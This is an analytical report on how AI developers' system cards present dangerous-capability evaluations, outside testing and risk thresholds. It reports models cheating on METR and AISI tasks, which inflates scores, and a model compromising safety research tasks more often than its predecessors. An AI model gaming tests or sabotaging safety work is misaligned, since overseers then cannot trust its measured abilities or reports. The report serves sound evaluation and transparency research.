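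None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure can understate ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have managed without it. Leaving out attempts with cheating is unbiased only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the hard tasks drop out and the estimate is too high. Counting cheating as success measures a real ability to get around tests, but not the software skill the test is for. The usual rule seems the most sensible for a headline figure, provided the results under the other two appear beside it.

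All three figures also depend on METR catching the cheating, because any cheating it missed counts as an honest success and pushes the estimate up. METR concluded that none of the figures was a robust measurement. Its earlier estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a much narrower range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom, compared with almost 900 times for GPT-5.6 Sol with cheating left out. The top of the GPT-5.6 Sol range is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

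METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, not on its own measurement.

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reported that METR had detected an unusually high rate of cheating and did not consider the time horizon robust. The card linked to METR's report but left out its three estimates, which ranged from about a day and a half of work to nearly seven weeks. OpenAI suggested that the cheating may reflect training for persistence, which can lead a model to keep pursuing a task beyond its limits.

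The card also includes AISI's finding that Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples in its cyber tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. The rate depends on the test as well as the model, which may explain why this seems to conflict with METR's finding. METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task can also affect the rate. The summary omits how AISI scored those samples, so readers can't tell whether cheating affected the cyber scores a few pages earlier.

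OpenAI's own tests mostly follow METR's usual rule. In the test of improving existing models, another AI model looks for invalid strategies, such as training on the test data, and gives zero to any attempt it classifies as cheating. In ExploitGym, an AI judge must confirm that the model used the intended flaw. The text doesn't include the number of attempts that scored zero for this reason in either test. With that number, readers could tell whether a model scored low because it couldn't do the task or because it often cheated.

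## Do reports show how test results led to the risk judgement?

Reports usually show only part of how test results led to the risk judgement. Developers state their judgement of a model's risk and publish many of the scores behind it, but they rarely say which scores would have changed it. This omission matters more as models improve. Once a model does well on nearly every test, the developer has to use other means to decide whether it is below a capability threshold, and those are harder for outsiders to check.

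### What would make the judgement checkable

To check how a developer got from test scores to a judgement such as "below the threshold" or "treated as high risk", a reader needs the cutoff the developer set in advance for each test. The reader also needs the rule for combining tests, since a model rarely does well or badly on all of them.

The rule for combining test results can determine the risk judgement by itself. Suppose a developer runs four independent tests with cutoffs at expert level, and the model is exactly as good as the experts, so it has an even chance of beating each cutoff. The model would trigger stronger safeguards 94% of the time if the rule required at least one score above the cutoff, 31% if it required at least three, and 6% if it required all four. GPT-6 Astra beat the cutoff on three of OpenAI's four troubleshooting tests, and OpenAI treated it as High. A developer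 that required all four could have called the same scores reassuring.

STREAM asks developers to report what evidence would have changed their conclusion, which it calls "falsification" conditions, and whether they registered these conditions in advance. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three spring 2025 cards earned even partial credit on this criterion. They consider it especially important for developers to state what evidence would have led to a higher risk rating.

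Two of the companies had some of what readers need to connect test results to the risk judgement. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, so readers could see which thresholds the model had passed. It did not say which thresholds, or how many, the model would have had to pass to change Anthropic's conclusion. OpenAI had set "indicative thresholds" in advance but did not publish them. It has since disclosed more, and the Astra card includes cutoffs for tests such as ProtocolQA.

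### Conclusions that the scores don't explain

Stein-Perlman (2025) made this complaint more bluntly about the same generation of models in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He argued that the published results often looked strong, and that companies didn't explain why strong results indicated safety.

His clearest example is o3. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which means it placed them just below High. It reported four biology tests. o3 matched or beat the experts on three and did well on the fourth, which OpenAI described as close to saturation, the point at which a test can no longer distinguish between strong models. These scores don't show whether o3 could help a novice, and OpenAI didn't say what had persuaded it that the model was below High.

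Stein-Perlman found a different gap in the Claude 4 card, which covers Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic gave Opus 4 extra safeguards because it might have dangerous abilities, and argued that Sonnet 4 didn't need them, partly because it was less capable. But a model weaker than Opus 4 could still be dangerous. Anthropic had also written of an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7, that it no longer considered its LAB-Bench test valid for ruling out danger. It left this out of the Claude 4 card and wrote only that its models were below the threshold.

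The cyber claims had similar problems. OpenAI argued that its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking challenges, but it gave no figure for sufficient success, and its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them. Anthropic concluded that it had ruled out dangerous ability in Opus 4, although it reported that the model generally did better on three simulated networks than Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten two of them. Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to make its conclusion plausible, but it didn't publish its thresholds.

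Weak elicitation makes these problems worse, because a cutoff means little if the score depends heavily on the test set-up. On a subset of RE-Bench, Anthropic scored Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24, while METR had previously scored the older Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51. Google DeepMind's score on its only AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. Whether that model crossed a cutoff of 0.5 would have depended only on how many attempts Google DeepMind counted.

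Stein-Perlman calls his elicitation examples cherry-picked, and he didn't score the reports systematically. But his central point doesn't depend on those examples, and Reed and colleagues found the same gap using a rubric. He argues only that people outside the companies couldn't tell from the reports whether the models were dangerous, and that explaining what would change a company's mind "should be easy".

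### When Claude Opus 4.6 reached the thresholds

In February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic could easily rule this out if a model scored below levels it had set in advance on a group of benchmark tasks. That month, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those levels. It still concluded that the model was below AI R&D-4, relying mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees.

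Anthropic's inference is logically sound, because a model can pass short benchmark tasks and still be unable to do a researcher's job, which requires months of coherent work with other people. But the stated thresholds mattered less than a reader might have expected, because reaching them changed the kind of evidence Anthropic used and not its conclusion.

Anthropic's argument therefore relied heavily on the survey. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but disclosed that five of them had first answered otherwise. It contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

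METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the same survey, using some information that Anthropic hadn't published. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that fifteen people thought the model unlikely to meet the threshold and one hadn't said.

METR's more serious objection is that the lowest option staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same headline result as sixteen who put it at 1%, and a 40% chance of crossing a threshold for severe harm is not reassuring. METR suggests adding an option below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

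The survey's title and opening lines also told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the next safety level applied. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR rates both of these problems, and the sample size, as minor issues. But if the 16 respondents had been a random sample of research staff and all had said no, up to about 17% of that staff could still have said yes.

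METR also doubts that people can judge how much AI affects their own work, based on its earlier experiments with software developers. *The Memo* (2026), a newsletter, quotes the Opus 4.6 card as giving staff estimates of productivity gains from 30% to 700%. Jobs differ, but a range that wide suggests that some of the staff were guessing.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It judged the evidence in Anthropic's Risk Report inadequate to establish this, and relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a whole field. METR's agreement therefore supports Anthropic's judgement more than the reasoning behind it, and the evidence from public use came too late to inform the release decision.

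After Opus 4.5, Anthropic had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every more capable frontier model, to the standard AI R&D-4 required, so that compliance wouldn't depend on subjective judgements of ability. The only other safeguard AI R&D-4 required was a level of security that Anthropic already had in place, so if the survey was wrong, Anthropic would have had little more to do under its own policy.

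Anthropic had no such fallback for the other domains. Its judgement on biological weapons relied on a trial in which Opus 4.6 helped experts slightly less than Opus 4.5 had, and the experts' protocols still contained errors that would have caused failure. Anthropic said the conclusion was less clear than it would like, partly because restrictions on access to information limited its understanding of who might attempt an attack. In cybersecurity, Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of the Cybench challenges within 30 attempts, but Anthropic had no formal threshold to compare this with.

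Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6, but that its process was "breaking down" and wasn't on track to reliably get the answer right for Opus 5. He also thought every other developer's process was worse.

### Treating a model as dangerous when tests can't decide

In 2025, Anthropic hadn't established that Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it couldn't rule it out, so it applied the stronger safeguards. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight release documents from four companies and considered this the most explicit link between threshold, evidence and safeguard. Anthropic had described which results would rule the capability out, which would establish it, and a middle zone between them. Readers could see that Opus 4's results fell in the middle zone and that this led to the stronger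 safeguards.

Anthropic makes the same kind of decision in its newest card in the panel. It writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and it treats the model as if it could. The advantage of this precaution is that if the model can't give such help, the developer has only applied safeguards it didn't need.

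It also means the case for release depends on the safeguards, so readers need evidence about them. Samadi makes the same point about Meta's release of Muse Spark.

Developers that apply safeguards as a precaution may also report less about the model itself. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic explains that it may say less about whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place, since the answer then matters less to its overall assessment. This is a sensible use of limited time, but readers learn less about how far the model is past the threshold, which they would want to know if the safeguards failed.

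This approach works only for a threshold whose safeguards the developer is ready to apply. Anthropic's next threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

The evidence was mixed. Testers found Mythos 5 weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes. Chemists noticed that it made arithmetic errors and presented invented figures as confidently as those it had looked up. But in the crop disease exercise, generalists did better than specialists. Teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic concluded that the model doesn't replace most forms of world-class expertise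 but may now do so in a few areas.

This account is candid, but it leaves the threshold unclear. If replacing specialists in "a few areas" is below the threshold, readers need to know how many areas would be above it, and Anthropic doesn't say in its summary of the findings. It added new filters to Fable 5 and restricted access to Mythos 5's biological abilities, so it took some of the precautions without declaring the threshold crossed. It left a fuller discussion of the remaining risk to a later Risk Report, so readers at launch had its verdict, that the risk was low but higher than for any earlier model, without all of the reasoning.

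Anthropic comes closer to making a checkable claim about AI research. Its current threshold covers models that dramatically accelerate research as well as those that fully automate it, which addresses METR's objection that progress could speed up a great deal while people still set the direction. Anthropic places Mythos 5 below the threshold because the model doesn't seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones, and because the company hasn't seen a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. Others could in principle check for a doubling, and finding one would count against Anthropic's conclusion.

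Anthropic's second reason rests partly on an index of model ability over time. Mythos 5 is about as far above the historical trend as Mythos Preview was, which suggests that progress between them ran at about the historical pace and fits Anthropic's view. But the index can only show whether earlier models sped up the work that produced Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 itself speeds up research, the effect will appear in its successors, after the release decision. The executive summary is also more reassuring than the detailed finding, since it describes the model as on the expected trendline and leaves out the departure.

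The staff survey may no longer play a part in the risk judgement. The contents list of the Mythos Preview card includes a section for survey results and the Fable 5 card's does not, though both include sections on the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers. Readers can assess a concrete failure more easily than a survey answer. However, the company picks the examples, and a model that fails in five documented cases could still succeed in most others.

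### Simula's comparison of cards

A main theme of *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* is whether a summary reflects the underlying evidence. CAISS is the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory. Its researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed how open and verifiable the documents were, and didn't test the models.

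Simula's strongest example comes from tests by the UK's AISI, which Anthropic included in the card. In these tests, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula calls the treatment of such regressions the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows. The executive summary supports the complaint on this point, because it calls the model's behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and doesn't mention the sevenfold increase. But Simula's article gives only the ratio, and the rate could still be low if it was very low in older versions.

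Simula also found a decline on self-harm, but the complaint is weaker there because Anthropic mentions those regressions in the executive summary. Simula also criticises a measure that reduced the model's performance on advanced tasks without users being told. This is probably the first version of the safeguard against using Fable 5 to build rival AI systems. Anthropic changed that safeguard by 11 June, two days after release, and its apps now tell users when an older model answers instead.

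Simula also found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results because they depend on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to the public. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and comparable regressions in the GPT-5.5 documents. Anthropic disclosed more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination (test answers leaking into the training data), though it had stopped disclosing some contamination details.

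Simula's finding in Anthropic's favour is valid but addresses only part of the problem. Comparisons with rivals and checks for leaked answers make a score more trustworthy, but readers can't learn from them what Anthropic would have concluded from a different score.

### Stated cutoffs or overall judgement

The developers' best reply to these criticisms is that fixed cutoffs can be wrong. If Anthropic had strictly followed its benchmark thresholds for AI research, it would have had to declare that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, a conclusion that METR's outside evidence contradicts. Developers can also use their judgement to consider evidence that benchmarks miss. Anthropic based its strongest warning about Mythos 5 and novel weapons on an exercise with six teams, which would have been left out under a rule based only on automated tests. Reed and colleagues accept that developers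 may have justifiable reasons to prefer an overall judgement, because the science is young and nobody is sure how much weight each kind of evidence deserves.

Reed and colleagues ask for something less strict than a binding cutoff. They want developers to publish, in advance, an indicative set of results that would signal substantially more risk than expected, and to revise it when they learn something new. Public revisions would also be informative. METR and Mowshowitz could see that the argument for Opus 4.6 had changed only because Anthropic had set thresholds for it and then admitted that the model had reached them.

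Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI systems are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She therefore thinks auditing those claims would achieve little. In her view, what the field lacks most is concrete evidence, and companies should publish much more of it, in enough detail that readers can form their own conclusions without trusting someone else's judgement.

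Cotra gives three reasons for openness. Companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, because legal and social barriers make private sharing difficult. Outside scientists would have different incentives from company staff, since they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from moving fast. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She concedes that full openness isn't achievable, and notes that METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

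Her argument applies well to the thresholds for AI research. Anthropic could print the anonymised answers of 16 employees, with the exact questions, on a single page, and readers could decide how much weight to give the five who first answered otherwise. It applies less well to weapons, because the most convincing evidence may be a workable plan. Stating the conditions in advance is a better substitute there, since it reveals nothing about how to build a weapon. Before the crop disease exercise, Anthropic could have written down how many generalist teams would have to beat the specialists for it to treat Mythos 5 as able to replace specialists. Two of the three teams did, and readers would now know whether that result was close to the threshold or past it.

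## Do reports say what outside testers could do and what they found?

Developers usually name the organisations that tested a model before release and summarise what they found. They seldom disclose how long the testers had, who paid them or who had final approval of the text. These details can change what a finding means. "No serious concerns" is much stronger evidence from a team that spent a month with an unfiltered model than from one that spent four days with a model that kept refusing requests.

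### What a reader needs to know

OpenAI bases some of its confidence in GPT-6 Astra's safeguards on "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing". From that phrase alone, readers learn only that someone outside the company took part. To judge how much outside testing is worth, they need to know

- who tested the model, and what expertise they had;
- which version they tested;
- how long they had it;
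- what access they had, and which safeguards stayed on;
- who paid them, and whether they have other business with the developer;
- who could edit or veto the published account;
- whether they published a report of their own.

A developer that controls the text can summarize an outside tester's findings accurately and still omit a result. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, omitted METR's three time-horizon estimates.

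### What the companies disclosed

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index has two indicators on this subject. One covers tests that outsiders run on a model before release. The other covers outside reviews of the developer's own tests and its interpretation of the results.

The institute found no company among the nine that mentioned an outside review. Most scores in a system card come from the developer's own tests, so readers have only the developer's word for them. METR came close to such a review when it examined Anthropic's argument about AI research and Claude Opus 4.6, but it covered only one domain.

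Outside testing before release is more common. Four companies described some, as the table shows. A dash means that the institute recorded nothing.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | AISI | AISI, its US counterpart CAISI, SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo Research and others | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Eight, including Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and Deloitte |
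| Most open access given to any tester | Pre-release versions, with the model's reasoning visible in alignment tests | Helpful-only model | Safety filters off | Helpful-only model |
| Longest access | – | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | – |
| Payment | – | Offered to all; some decline | Paid | – |
| Publication | AISI may publish after Anthropic's review | Testers may publish pre-release findings after OpenAI's review | Google's own summary | – |

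Of the other five companies, xAI did not specify any outside testing in its card for Grok 4.1, and Z.ai told the institute it had commissioned none. The institute found no public mention by DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral of outside testing. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only model here from the panel of current cards.

The table makes the cards look more informative than they are, because much of what the institute recorded about duration, payment and publication at OpenAI and Google came from its survey of the companies. Anthropic named its tester and described the publication terms, but did not answer the survey's questions on duration and independence.

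OpenAI's survey answers show how much a developer can disclose with little effort. It listed AISI, CAISI and METR as having no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependency on it. It left SecureBio, Irregular and Apollo Research off both lists, though it wrote that none of them has governance ties to OpenAI. It also disclosed that outside testing finished after GPT-5.5 was in broad use inside the company, while Meta reported finishing outside testing before broad internal use. The order matters because some risks, such as a model sabotaging research, can arise before any customer has access.

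Google reported in the survey that it had documented every change made to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and the institute credited it with doing so. But Google added in a comment that the changes were very minor and that the model's card doesn't mention them. Someone who reads only the card therefore wouldn't know that the tested and released versions differ.

### When the tester publishes its own report

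OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, included results from SecureBio's biology tests. SecureBio (2026) also published its own report. From 2 to 9 April, it had access to two pre-release versions of the model with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The newer version scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, beating every human expert who had taken it. Three staff scientists with PhDs also spent a total of about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the models.

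SecureBio also reported what it could not establish. The newer version partly or completely refused 23% of attempts at a task on evading the screening that DNA suppliers use, and it refused so often on a set of protein design tasks that SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions. SecureBio did not test systematically for jailbreaks, so it was unsure whether the safeguards would hold against a determined user. It concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan remained a critical biosecurity concern.

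Some refusals contained part of the answer. In one case the model declined to recommend a protein design tool for a dual-use purpose, then listed several suitable tools. A card that reported only the refusal rate would make this behaviour look safe, and a card that scored every refusal as a failure to answer could understate what a user would learn.

In the table above, OpenAI's "two to three weeks" is the longest access that any tester had. The report shows that SecureBio had eight days. OpenAI gave at least one tester a helpful-only model, but the versions that SecureBio tested refused too often to fit that description. A card or survey that gives only the best terms any tester got can therefore overstate the terms for the tester whose findings matter most.

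SecureBio did get a helpful-only version of the next model, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). That version set a new high score on the DNA screening task, using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. The version with safeguards refused the task, so SecureBio would have learned nothing about the model's ability there from that version alone.

Readers can also compare published reports with one another. SecureBio reported that the newer GPT-5.5 version scored 53% on World Class Bio, a test of very rare expert knowledge. Its later report put GPT-5.6 Sol at 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for GPT-5.5. The released GPT-5.5 may have been better than the version SecureBio first tested, which is one reason readers need to know which version each score is for.

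### When the card is the only account

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only arrangement Google reported to the Future of Life Institute for publishing outside testers' findings was a summary that Google wrote and had the final say over. Google named three testers and four areas of risk (weapons, cyber, loss of control and manipulation) but did not say which tester examined which area. The institute's notes on Google's documents list subjects that outsiders examined, such as strategic deception and extremism, but no results.

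Readers have no account from the testers of when they did the work, what the model refused, what they lacked time to try, or whether they agreed with Google's reading of their findings. Google says that it vets testers for independence, does not log their prompts by default and never makes payment depend on their conclusions. These practices are sensible, but readers have only Google's word that it follows them.

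SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 records that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first frontier model SecureBio had tested to outscore every expert on the Virology Capabilities Test. The Gemini card doesn't include this result, which would help readers judge Google's claim that the model was below its alert threshold. Google did not list SecureBio among the pre-release testers, so SecureBio may have tested the model only after release.

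### Audit cards

Outside testers' own reports may not disclose everything about the testing. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers, on how thoroughly they described the circumstances of the testing. Each topic received 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information or 2 for a comprehensive account. Reports averaged 1.25 on what the testers evaluated, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on integrity, which covers how the developer chose and paid the testers.

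The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and AISI all scored zero on integrity, and only three of them scored above zero on access. The three reports that earned any points for integrity all came from developers, mostly for describing contracts with the people who supplied human baselines. Independent testers were no more open than developers about the terms of their own work.

Staufer and colleagues propose that every evaluation come with an "audit card" covering six subjects:

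1. who the auditors are, including their expertise and background;
2. what they evaluated, and when the findings will go out of date;
3. how they did it;
4. what access, computing power, time and funding they had;
5. how they were chosen and paid;
6. who reviewed the work, and how outsiders can send corrections.

For each item on an audit card, the auditors would justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. A developer could include the card as a section of its system card. A report that said it had no review and explained why would earn full marks under this scheme, because the scores measure disclosure rather than quality.

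The proposal would have filled most of the gaps in the Gemini 3.1 Pro account. It also adds work for testers who are already short of time, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge. But a tester already knows its dates, its level of access and its funding, so the most neglected items are probably the easiest to report. None of the six developer policies that Staufer and colleagues checked called for disclosure of auditors' access and resources.

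### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has since created AEF-1, a shared standard for outside evaluations. It sets minimum conditions for the tests and includes questions about those conditions and conflicts of interest. An audit card records a test's conditions but doesn't set a minimum for them.

SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, explains how it applies the standard. It asks for model versions without safety filters or safety training, and states in its public report if its access was inadequate. It accepts funding for some engagements with companies and discloses which. It chooses its own methods and controls its own write-up. Developers see the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio says whether any redactions materially affect its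 conclusions.

SecureBio's disclosure on GPT-6 Astra, described in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), shows why it helps to disclose the limits of outside testing. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days. AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Without the disclosure, readers could easily mistake a narrow assessment for a full one.

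AEF-1 is voluntary. A tester that adopts it can report bad terms but can't force a developer to improve them. SecureBio went ahead with its Astra assessment despite having far less time than the standard suggests. That seems defensible, since a short test with stated limits is more useful than none, but it also means the developer loses little by offering too little time.

### Unequal power and conflicts of interest

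Other outside testers have also had short deadlines like SecureBio's. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, thinks this happens because the companies "have all the bargaining power". A tester that refuses the terms loses its access, and the company can usually release the model anyway.

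Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They want auditors to disclose financial relationships, work under standard terms and observe a waiting period when moving between auditing and industry jobs. Many of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, which could gain from a larger role for auditors, but the disclosure rules would constrain those organisations too.

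Outside evaluators can have conflicts of interest even if AI companies don't pay them. According to NPR, METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that early access to models and free computing power give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a business partnership to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies, and the two companies' press releases on the evaluation work did not address the possible conflict. Accenture's evaluators may well do honest work, but any card or report that cites them should disclose the partnership.

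Developers have reasons for limiting access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, endorses outside assessments "where appropriate" in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) and stresses that they should be secure. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that pre-release findings fall under a confidentiality agreement that protects its private information, and that technical feasibility can limit how many queries testers may run. Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety-relevant details should stay confidential. These are good reasons to restrict who sees a model's internal workings or a hazardous result, but they don't justify omitting from a card how many days testers had or whether the developer paid them.

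Outside testers sometimes limit what is tested or published. METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because it lacked capacity and gave priority to a longer-term assessment with OpenAI. OpenAI also says that some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private. If a card doesn't explain why a tester is missing, readers can't tell whether the tester was busy, objected to the terms, or was never asked.

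## Why do developers leave details out?

Developers rarely explain why a card omits a particular detail. Outsiders have suggested five reasons: the detail could help an attacker, it could leak into training data and spoil the test, it has commercial value, the staff ran out of time, or the company looks better without it. No published study seems to have examined the reasons directly, for example by interviewing the people who write the cards or comparing drafts with the final text. Reed and colleagues offer their explanations only as possibilities, and add a simpler one, that nobody at the company had thought of the detail.

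The best available evidence of why developers leave details out comes from comparing companies. If a rival has published the same kind of detail without evident harm, the risk of misuse can't by itself explain the omission. The comparison can't establish the actual reason, and there may be several. It is also weaker for details about weapons, where harm could go unnoticed because an attacker wouldn't reveal which document helped. It works best when nobody can describe how the detail would help an attacker.

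### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

Companies have worked out misuse more fully than any other reason for leaving details out. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes information hazards, which are facts an attacker could use, from attention hazards, which arise when a report makes people aware of a way to misuse AI that they hadn't considered. Its guidelines, which reflect early thinking among member companies, sort the contents of a biological evaluation by who should see them.

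| Tier | Who sees it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question and scientific domain; high-level methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of human participants; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key suppliers | Full threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed analysis of results\*; enhancements such as scaffolds and fine-tuning\* |
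| Private | The developer and others responsible for safeguards, sometimes government agencies | Specific weaknesses in the model\*; training data; private datasets |

An asterisk marks an item whose tier can change with the results. For example, a developer might normally name the model it tested, but not if the results pointed attackers to an unreleased model with a serious weakness. The Forum would let developers share details of such a weakness more widely once they had fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

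The public tier includes more than many cards disclose. It covers concerns about statistical power, one example question with the hazardous parts removed, and human baselines, which the Forum thinks "likely would not exacerbate risks". The Forum, the companies' own industry body, considered misuse before recommending that companies publish these items.

The Forum's guidelines are stricter on uplift trials, whose detailed methods it would keep private or share only within trusted networks. Yet the Forum helped fund a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, who published its recruitment, training and results in detail. The trial used a harmless virus, which probably made publication easier.

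The Forum also reports that some experts think a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim. If the model has crossed a threshold, they argue, the developer might publish little beyond the overall risk level. Recent cards show almost the opposite pattern. Google placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its alert threshold and named no ChemBio test. OpenAI and Anthropic treat their latest models as able to help with known weapons, and both published scores.

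### Intervals, question counts and expert scores

Concern about misuse explains very little of why developers leave out statistics. In the spring 2025 cards, Google gave confidence intervals for its virology test but no expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. Each developer therefore left out something that a rival had published about a version of the same test. It's also hard to see what an attacker would gain from learning that a score might be five points higher.

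Anthropic disclosed that its private set of bioweapons questions had 33 items, but its Fable 5 card gives no count for the better-known Virology Capabilities Test. The missing count can hardly be more sensitive than the one Anthropic disclosed. Anthropic refers readers to earlier cards for details of its virology tests, so it may have left the count out to avoid repetition.

The other legitimate reasons for leaving details out don't explain these omissions much better. Publishing the number of questions in a test can't contaminate training data, and an expert score that someone else has published isn't a trade secret. Lack of time doesn't explain Google's missing expert scores either. Google published its card on 27 June 2025, ten weeks after OpenAI's and five weeks after Anthropic's. Reed and colleagues took the expert scores they later added to Google's chart from three papers, the newest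 of which had been public since April.

### Example questions

Misuse and contamination are both more plausible reasons for leaving out example questions. A question about enhancing a pathogen might reveal which steps matter, and a model that had seen the question in training could answer from memory. But misuse is a reason to redact the question, as OpenAI did in 2024, rather than omit it altogether.

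Contamination is a good reason to keep a whole test private, but publishing one example does little damage. If a future model memorised one question from a 33-question test, its score would rise by at most about three percentage points, and the developer could prevent this by dropping the question from the score. FutureHouse had already published ProtocolQA, so another example from it would add almost no risk.

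Developers might leave out some details because other companies own the tests. According to Reed and colleagues, Anthropic's bioweapons questions came from the consulting firm Deloitte, and other tests came from SecureBio. A supplier that sells access to a private test has a commercial reason to limit what its customers publish about it. If a contract forbids publishing these details, the developer could say so in one sentence.

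### Elicitation and trade secrets

The case for secrecy is strongest for elicitation, which means drawing out more of a model's dangerous abilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates elicitation from testing for those abilities, and warns that elicitation methods could be sensitive to share. A scaffold that makes a model much better at planning laboratory work would be useful to attackers and competitors.

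*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes levels of disclosure even for information shared only with outside evaluators. At the minimal level, a company shares its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) and the model's tools and permissions. At the fullest level, it also shares how its scaffold is built, which could expose valuable intellectual property and help attackers if it leaked. One suggested protection is a server that cuts off the evaluator's access after an agreed period.

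Experts disagree about which details developers should publish. Many want elicitation methods made public, but there wasn't enough consensus, so the Forum put them in its trusted tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that developers could publish the hours they spent on elicitation, or general principles such as the use of tools.

Rival developers have already published much of this general information about how they run tests. Meta reported sampling up to ten responses per task in one ChemBio test, and OpenAI reported a pass@4 score and the tools used. For cyber tests, OpenAI also gave time limits and plotted scores against the tokens used. A token budget reveals no technique, and if it is safe to publish for cyber tests, it is probably safe to publish for biology tests too.

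None of the companies in the earlier comparisons is known to have published full prompts or scaffold designs for its weapons tests, so comparing rivals can't rule out misuse concerns or commercial secrecy as the reason for leaving them out. Outsiders also can't easily tell the two reasons apart, because a company that wants to protect a commercial advantage can truthfully say that the same information might help an attacker.

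### Release schedules

Developers write system cards quickly. McCaslin and colleagues describe "aggressive commercial schedules" that put many internal teams and outside evaluators under intense time pressure, which they think raises the risk of errors. This pressure plausibly explains both the mistakes that companies correct days after a release and the lack of work that takes weeks, such as recruiting experts for a baseline.

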